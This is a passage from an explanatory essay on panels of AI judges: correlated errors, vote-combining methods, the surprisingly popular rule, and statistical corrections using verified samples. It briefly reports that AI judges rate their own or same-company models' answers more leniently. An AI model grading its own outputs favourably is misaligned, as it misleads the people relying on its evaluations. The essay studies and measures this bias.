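In this formula, n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging n independent measurements divides their variance by n, but if their errors are correlated, it divides the variance only by the effective number, which is smaller. The effective number describes how much information the panel adds but does not directly predict how accurate the majority will be. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, and five judges already provide the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes.

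The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli recorded how often each model confused each label with the others on easy, medium and hard pairs, then simulated votes with the same error rates but no connection between judges. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. (This is higher than Condorcet's 90% partly because wrong votes can split between two labels.)

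Kohli attributes only about 7% of the 22-point gap to shared difficulty. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a pair that is easy for people and hard for language models counted as easy. Some of the remaining gap may come from such pairs.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. On 51 pairs all nine were wrong, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if the judges made mistakes independently. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. No method of counting votes could have recovered the right label on these 51 pairs, because no judge chose it.

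Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels hardly changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason before answering raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The average correlation was only slightly lower for two models from different companies (0.39) than for two from the same company (about 0.44). The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

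A much larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, polled 32 models on the same kind of sentence pairs and on two related datasets that Kohli had also used. The formula gave the panel between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

### A key made from 100 annotators

Kohli's answer key is a consensus of human annotators, so a shared "error" may be a case where the models were right or the sentences were ambiguous. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 were among the one-third of pairs that annotators disagreed on most. On average, about 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

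Mistakes in the answer key can also make independent judges' errors look correlated. Suppose independent judges are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, but the key is wrong on 10% of the questions. Whenever the key is wrong, all the judges who answered correctly are marked wrong. The correlation between their marked errors would be 0.39, and the formula would count nine judges as 2.18 votes, the same as in Kohli's study.

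This probably isn't the main explanation for Kohli's result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the answer key is fixed in advance. A fixed key can contain errors too, but the RewardBench result doesn't depend on how 100 people split over a pair of sentences. The shared mistakes are probably real, though the 51 pairs are not a reliable count of them.

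Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison favours people, because the simulated annotators came from the same group whose majority labels served as the answer key. The simulation also drew their labels independently for each pair, so it leaves out some habits that real annotators might share.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, an answer key that records only the most common label counts the other two as equally wrong. Li and colleagues instead compared the 32 models' votes with the full distribution of human answers. The panel reproduced that distribution about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would have.

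### Estimating each judge's error rates from the votes

If some judges are better than others, their votes should count for more. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates without an answer key:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. For each judge, count how often the judge gives each label when the provisional answer is, say, "contradiction".
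3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

Weighting judges' votes by their accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose one judge who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are each right 70% of the time say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the first judge's vote favours yes by 9 to 1. The other two votes together favour no by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so yes is the more probable answer.

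Multiplying the odds like this assumes that, once the correct answer is fixed, the judges err independently. When six of nine judges share a mistake, the method begins by taking that mistake as the answer. It then rates those six as accurate and the three correct judges as unreliable, so the next round may give the mistake even more weight.

The table shows Kohli's results on four tests. MNLI is the set of sentence pairs described above, SNLI is a similar set, and AlphaNLI is a set of questions about which of two explanations fits a story better.

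| Test | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene had its best result on AlphaNLI, where it closed 0.8 of the 7.6 points between the majority vote's accuracy and the predicted accuracy, or about 11%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires an answer key, did no better. A third method, which used the correlations to choose the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. Kohli therefore left it out of the headline figure of 11%.

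### Wrong answers that a judge accepts as right

Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between the models under test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%, though even unrelated models might exceed that because some wrong options are more tempting. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so judges on a panel of the best models would tend to make similar mistakes.

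Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for scoring the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. An invented test of 100 questions shows both effects. The judge answers 80 correctly, and when it and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

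| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Really correct | 60 | 90 |
| Correct, and the judge agrees | 55 | 75 |
| Correct, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong in the same way as the judge | 9 | 3 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 78 |

The stronger model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 14. In general, a judge inflates a score by the number of mistakes it shares with the model, minus the number of questions only the model gets right. Kim and colleagues found that the inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A judge that grades against a reliable reference answer would avoid much of this problem, because it would not have to rely on its own.

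The models in these studies are mostly from 2025 or earlier. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer ones in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, asking whether a different kind of judge would make different mistakes. They compared two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had graded. The decision models give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text.

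The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven test sets with graded scales. The three language models judged the same 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) matched Jev's. The researchers expected 50.3% to match if the errors were independent. They calculated that figure from how often each language model gave the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and human grade, so it accounts for a general tendency to mark low. The language models matched 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

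Human raters had also disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these may not be mistakes. The Decider is less independent of the other judges than its design suggests, because its training data include examples labelled by a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna. Still, more expensive versions of the language models repeated most of the same errors. Taking the middle verdict of several judges never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate judge alone.

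### Agreement among models without agreement with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) again uses human opinion as the reference standard, but it also measures how well people agree with each other. It tested 42 AI judges on material in Indian languages. In one part, five of the judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight languages. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

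| What they rated | Two people | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up claims | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the last two qualities, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as two people agreed with each other. On the checkable requirements, the figure was 88%. Someone who looked only at agreement among the AI judges would have seen no problem with any of the three.

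Mukherjee and colleagues call the last two qualities subjective. That label fits the acceptability of language better than it fits made-up claims, which anyone with the right sources could check. Human raters' agreement on made-up claims was only 0.36, so some of the mismatch could be due to the raters' own mistakes.

The researchers also averaged the scores of several AI judges and compared the result with the average of two people. On the checkable requirements, two AI judges were enough to match a third person. On acceptable language, the correlation rose from about 0.25 with one judge to 0.38 with five, compared with 0.43 for a third person. On made-up claims, it rose from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.44 for a third person. Averaging closed most of the gap between a single AI judge and a third person. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not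 close the rest, but for made-up claims the estimated shortfall is very small and depends on extrapolating from five judges.

Afrasyab's medical study found that the way a panel combines its votes can matter more than its size. Four AI judges and two clinicians assessed whether a chatbot's replies allowed properly for missing information. All four AI judges approved more replies than the stricter clinician, who approved 52%. The table shows how well different voting rules matched each clinician on the same 50 replies.

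| Rule for approving a reply | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with more lenient clinician | Approvals the stricter clinician rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 | 9 |
| At least two of four judges | 0.30 | 0.35 | 16 |
| At least three of four judges | 0.39 | 0.33 | 12 |
| All four judges | 0.56 | 0.38 | 8 |

Pooling verdicts can't remove a leniency that every judge shares, but requiring unanimity partly offsets it. Grok alone agreed with the stricter clinician about as well as the unanimous panel did, and it agreed with the other clinician better than the panel did. Afrasyab treats this comparison as exploratory because the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The results give no sign that adding judges made the verdicts more valid, though they don't show that Grok is the best judge.

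### What a panel still offers

Kohli's panel compares poorly with its best judge, but identifying that judge requires an answer key. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the sentence pairs, so a judge picked at random would score, on average, 4.5 points below the majority vote. A panel can also outperform every one of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations did so despite providing only about 2.6 effective votes.

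A panel's accuracy also depends on which judges are in it. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges and found that the most accurate individual judges never made up the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with lower-ranked judges whose errors were less similar raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. These gains may shrink on new questions, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the panels and to score them.

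Using several judges also limits the effect of one biased judge. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge in Afrasyab's study, it rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, the second-lowest rate of the four models tested. The other three judges put the figure at 30%. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, and the estimate of its extra leniency towards itself is uncertain.

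Disagreement between judges is probably the most useful thing a panel produces, because it identifies answers that need a closer look. In Kohli's study, the majority was right on 90.9% of pairs when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when they were not. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in human grading in *CulturalRiddles*. Native speakers wrote riddles for 62 communities, such as one asking for the name of "the German 9/11", which refers to 9 November. Two AI judges marked models' answers, and two native speakers also marked some of them. The native speakers disagreed with each other in 27% of cases where the AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times as often as when the AI judges agreed.

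On these riddles, each AI judge also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.80 in both cases. The researchers accepted an AI score only when both judges gave it, and left the other answers unscored. But the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, which this rule can't catch. For instance, both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

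On disputed items, outside evidence can help much more than another opinion. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had AI panels judge computer code and replaced one judge's vote with evidence such as the code's test results. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the panel is split by one vote. On those items, accuracy rose by 10.4 to 23.3 points in the three main set-ups, and on other items it didn't change. The effective number of votes barely changed, so it did not reflect the improvement. If all nine judges approve faulty code, replacing one vote with a failed test still leaves an eight-to-one majority for approval.

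## Correcting for a majority that is wrong

Votes alone cannot show that most of the voters are wrong, so any correction needs extra information. One source is the voters' predictions of how everyone else will vote, which can sometimes identify the right answer to a single question. Another is a small sample of answers checked against the ground truth, which can be used to correct an overall score.

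### Philadelphia and the surprisingly popular answer

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many people think Philadelphia is. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether statements like "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" were true and what percentage of the others would say they were. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

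Suppose 65% of people answer yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predict that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the rule selects "no", although most people voted yes. The predictions are high because people who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and people who know it is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong.

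The rule can also select the majority answer. When the same researchers asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, most people correctly said yes, and the share who did was higher than the group had predicted. The rule works on a single question, whereas the Dawid–Skene method needs many.

### Two possible worlds

The argument for the rule compares two possible worlds. Let a be the share of people who would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and b the share who would vote yes if it were not. More people vote for an answer when it is true, because more of them have evidence for it, so a is larger than b. Both can be above 50%, and then the majority votes yes in either world.

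People know a and b, but not which world they live in. Someone who gives "yes" a probability of c will predict

yes votes = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Each person's prediction lies between b and a, so the average prediction does too. The actual yes vote is b if the true answer is "no", which is below the average prediction, and a if the true answer is "yes", which is above it. The correct answer therefore always gets more votes than people predicted. With a at 85%, b at 65% and an average c of 50%, the average prediction is 75%, as in the example.

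Prelec and colleagues prove this for ideal voters, under these assumptions:

- Everyone knows how the vote would split in each world.
- Each person has some private evidence, which is independent of other people's evidence once the truth is fixed, and weighs it correctly.
- People vote for the answer they find better supported, and predict honestly.
- The group is very large, and at least some people vote for the wrong answer.

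The first assumption is demanding, but the rule can still work when it doesn't fully hold. If people predict the vote only for the world they think more likely, those who are right predict accurately and those who are wrong still underestimate the vote for the correct answer. If they have no idea how others will vote and predict an even split, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote.

Asking people how confident they are is not enough to correct a wrong majority. The paper proves this with two modelled questions that have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers. The average predictions in the table follow from the model's numbers.

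| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong.

### State capitals, skin lesions and paintings

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, and another group answered 80 general knowledge questions. Dermatologists classified 80 biopsied skin lesions as benign or malignant. Art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 artworks.

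Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. For the 290 items that the paper counts as having confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits, which gave the rule little information. Both sets of questions were also unusually likely to mislead majorities. People are tempted to name a state's largest city as its capital, and the researchers had chosen the general knowledge questions so that the majority in a pilot study was wrong on about half. On questions where majorities are usually right, the rule would have fewer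 errors to correct.

The majority made a different kind of error on the artworks. An art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and so leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted that shared assumption once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

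### When nobody has the missing knowledge

The rule can only reveal knowledge that somebody in the group has. Prelec and colleagues promise the best answer given the available evidence, and that answer may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. In 2025, a complexity theorist who doubted that ω was 2 had no proof of another value. Polling the whole field and asking for predictions could have shown which way the evidence pointed, but not that the answer was 9/4.

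The rule also cannot overturn a unanimous answer. If everyone votes yes, the yes vote is 100%, and the predicted yes vote cannot be higher. The rule would therefore not have helped with the 100 MedQA questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer eight times.

Poor predictions can also make the rule reject a correct majority. If 90% of people answer an easy question correctly but predict that 95% will, the wrong answer is surprisingly popular. Real voters might make this mistake, although ideal voters would not. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

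### Language models as voters

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open-weight models. Each model answered each yes/no or true/false question 25 times and predicted what percentage of language models would give each answer. Neither this rule nor any of the four other ways of combining the 125 votes was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, every method performed at chance, as expected when no voter has the relevant knowledge.

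On 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. This is probably a result of how the questions were selected. The exam's organisers kept questions that AI models got wrong, and the models' individual answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time. With only two options, the opposite of the models' answer will usually match the answer key. The same reversal was no better than chance on the other tests.

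Some models can sometimes give the right answer when the majority is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The majority was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. But the rule also requires the models with the right answer to predict that the others will get it wrong, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in groups of language models.

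Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the rule can be less accurate than a majority vote when the voters are a few models of unequal ability. The researchers calculate the predictions from how often the models agree across many questions, instead of asking the models for them. In one example, two models are always right and two guess at random between two answers. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The two reliable models always agree, so each one's vote is predictable from the other's. The guessers' agreement is more surprising, so the rule picks their wrong answer. Overall, the rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

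Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse version, which uses the votes expected if each of the other models had answered differently. They also use the pattern of agreement to estimate each model's accuracy and weight its vote. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a majority of four models scored 89.3%, the inverse rule 90.0% and the weighted vote 90.4%. On the questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the majority scored 17.2%, the inverse rule 18.7% and the weighted vote 24.8%, so even the best method got about three-quarters of them wrong.

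In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but it better indicated how likely each verdict was to be right. For language models, predictions of how others will vote have so far been a poor substitute for checking some of the answers.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

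Researchers need to verify only a sample of answers if they want to learn how often a model is right, rather than which of its answers are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. It uses the verified sample to estimate how often an AI judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

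Let t be the share of answers that are really right, r the judge's pass rate on right answers, and w its pass rate on wrong answers. The overall pass rate p combines the two:

p = r × t + w × (1 − t)

Rearranging gives the true share:

t = (p − w) / (r − w)

If the judge passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the observed pass rate is 80%, then the true share of right answers is t = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 72.7%. For example, if 800 of 1,100 answers are right, the judge passes 760 of them and 120 of the 300 wrong ones, which makes 880 passes, or 80%.

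This judge overrates models that are right less than about 89% of the time and underrates more accurate ones. When a model is very accurate, the judge has few wrong answers to pass by mistake and many right answers to fail by mistake. The judge also shrinks the differences between models, so a real lead of 10 points shows up as only 5.5.

The correction restores the differences to their full size by dividing by r − w, here 0.55, which also magnifies any error in the measured rates. If r and w are almost equal, the judge's verdicts barely separate right answers from wrong ones, and the corrected score is close to useless.

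Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. Human votes on a tenth of the pairs were enough to reduce the judge's average error for all six models. The 95% confidence intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. The human votes were also the reference standard, so the corrected scores estimate how often users preferred a model's answers, not how often those answers were correct.

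### Rates borrowed from another model

A single measurement of r and w is valid for every model the judge grades only if the judge treats all the models' answers alike. This is doubtful, because a judge may accept one model's fluent mistakes more often than another's clumsy ones, and it tends to accept errors that it would have made itself.

In this invented comparison, the judge passes 40% of model A's wrong answers but 60% of model B's:

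| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 72.7% | 60% |
| Right answers passed | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers passed | 40% | 60% |
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 81% |
| Corrected with A's rates | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 72.7% | 60% |

Correcting with A's rates increases B's false lead from 1 point to 1.8, although B is actually almost 13 points behind.

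Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. Two AI judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the gap between the two pass rates (r − w) was similar for both models in mathematics, at 64 and 67 points, but in biology it was 18 points for Gemma 3's answers and 53 for Qwen's. Using borrowed rates produced at least one comparison that confidently ranked the wrong model higher.

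Fiedler also simulated a judge with a gap of 30 points for one model and 60 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with one set of rates gave a worse estimate of the difference between them than leaving the scores uncorrected. Each model therefore needs its own verified answers, at least until someone shows that the judge's rates are stable across the models being compared. The difference between mathematics and biology suggests that each subject may need its own sample too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for this by letting a judge's error rates vary between groups of answers.

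### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a more general method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. As Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe it, the method starts with the judge's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average error found in a verified sample:

estimate = judge's average on the unverified answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on the verified answers

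Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 unverified answers. In a random sample of 200 verified answers, it passes 164 (82%), but only 149 (74.5%) are right. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 7.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the unverified answers is 80 − 7.5 = 72.5%. The verified answers alone would give an estimate of 74.5%. The corrected estimate is lower because it adjusts for the judge's higher pass rate on the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly more good answers than the rest.

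The true scores and the judge's scores can be numbers on a scale instead of pass or fail, and the judge can be a crowd of human raters. A tuned version of the method gives the judge's scores less weight the less informative they are, and no weight if they are uninformative.

The next table compares the methods for the judge that passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It assumes a random sample of 200 verified answers and an unlimited number of unverified ones. The margins come from the standard formulas.

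| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction from the two pass rates | ±8.0 points |
| Verified answers alone, without the judge | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points |

Correcting the pass rate is less precise here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human grading alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test. Lee and colleagues' formula does have an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a verified sample that is representative of the full set. The formula still works if the share of right answers differs between the verified sample and the full set, as long as the judge's two pass rates are the same in both.

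### At most half the checking

A good judge reduces the number of answers that people have to verify, but not without limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with random sampling, no unbiased method can make verified answers count for more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For the judge in the table, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 verified answers can do the work of 320 at most.

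They then consider a judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the answers of the model it grades. In that case ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the amount of verified data needed, however many answers it grades.

For example, say a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives 90 correct verdicts. The judge is most informative if it fails all ten wrong answers and mistakenly fails ten right ones. Even then, a failed answer is as likely to be right as wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 verified answers are as informative as 180 would be without the judge. If the judge instead passed all 100 answers, it would still be right 90% of the time but would provide no information.

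In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving was usually smaller than this limit. It exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped a little. The models tested are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. The limit matters most for the newest models, which are likely to be at least as good as any available judge. It doesn't apply where judging an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be right more often than the model.

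### Checking answers that everyone accepted

These corrections work only if the verified sample includes answers on which all the graders agreed, because that is where their shared errors are.

One solution is to draw separate random samples from the agreed and disputed answers, then weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a panel of judges agrees on 700 of 1,000 answers and splits on 300. Reviewers check the panel's verdicts on 100 answers from each group and find 6 errors among the agreed answers and 35 among the disputed ones. The panel's estimated error rate is

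0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 35% = 14.7%

The estimate comes to about 147 wrong verdicts, 42 of them unanimous. Checking only the disputed answers would have missed the unanimous ones. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would have overstated the error rate, at 20.5%, because disputed answers make up half the sample but only 30% of the full set.

The number of unanimous verdicts to check depends on the lowest error rate the reviewers want to detect. If a share e of the verdicts are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. If 5% are wrong, reviewers need to check at least 59 to have a 95% chance of finding an error, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049.

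| Error rate among agreed answers | Answers to check for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

For the unanimous MedQA answers, 13.4% of which were wrong, a sample of 21 would have been enough. Finding an error takes fewer checks than measuring how common errors are. Estimating a 5% error rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 456 checks. If the 59 checks turn up no errors, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To draw the same conclusion even if one error turns up, they need to plan for 93 checks.

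These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every wrong answer they see. If they catch only six in ten, a 5% error rate looks like 3%, and they need to check 99 answers instead of 59. Reviewers should also work out each answer from the statute, test result or other source before seeing the panel's verdict, so that it doesn't influence theirs.
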